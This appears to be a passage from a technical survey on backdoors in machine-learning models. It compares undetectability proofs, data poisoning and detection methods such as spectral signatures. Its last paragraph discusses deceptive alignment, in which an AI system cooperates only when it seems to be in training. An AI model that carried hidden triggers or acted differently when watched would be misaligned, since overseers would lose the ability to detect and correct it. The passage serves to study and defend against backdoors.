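The undetectability proofs assume that the attacker controls the random numbers, the weights or the whole program. Someone who publishes poisoned web pages controls none of these. By Kaneko's theorem, poisoned labels can't give a model a trigger condition that no efficient method can learn, but an attacker who builds the model can write such a condition into it directly.

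In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues judged that poisoning would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because of defences such as spectral signatures. Choudhary and colleagues also cite evidence that poisoning can leave traces in a network's internal representations. Both claims are based on research on classifiers, and the spectral method requires access to the training data.

A backdoor without cryptographic protection can still be very hard to find. The most successful scanners rely on what the model has memorised, and no theorem guarantees that a poisoned model will have memorised enough for them to work.

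Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns by itself to cooperate only when it seems to be in training. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscation in their proof, but that a trained network could plausibly be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still struggle to understand how such networks work. A developer who has the training data and a record of the training process might still have enough information to recognise the trigger. In their own construction, a defender who had the secret key the attacker used to build the function could easily recognise the trigger.
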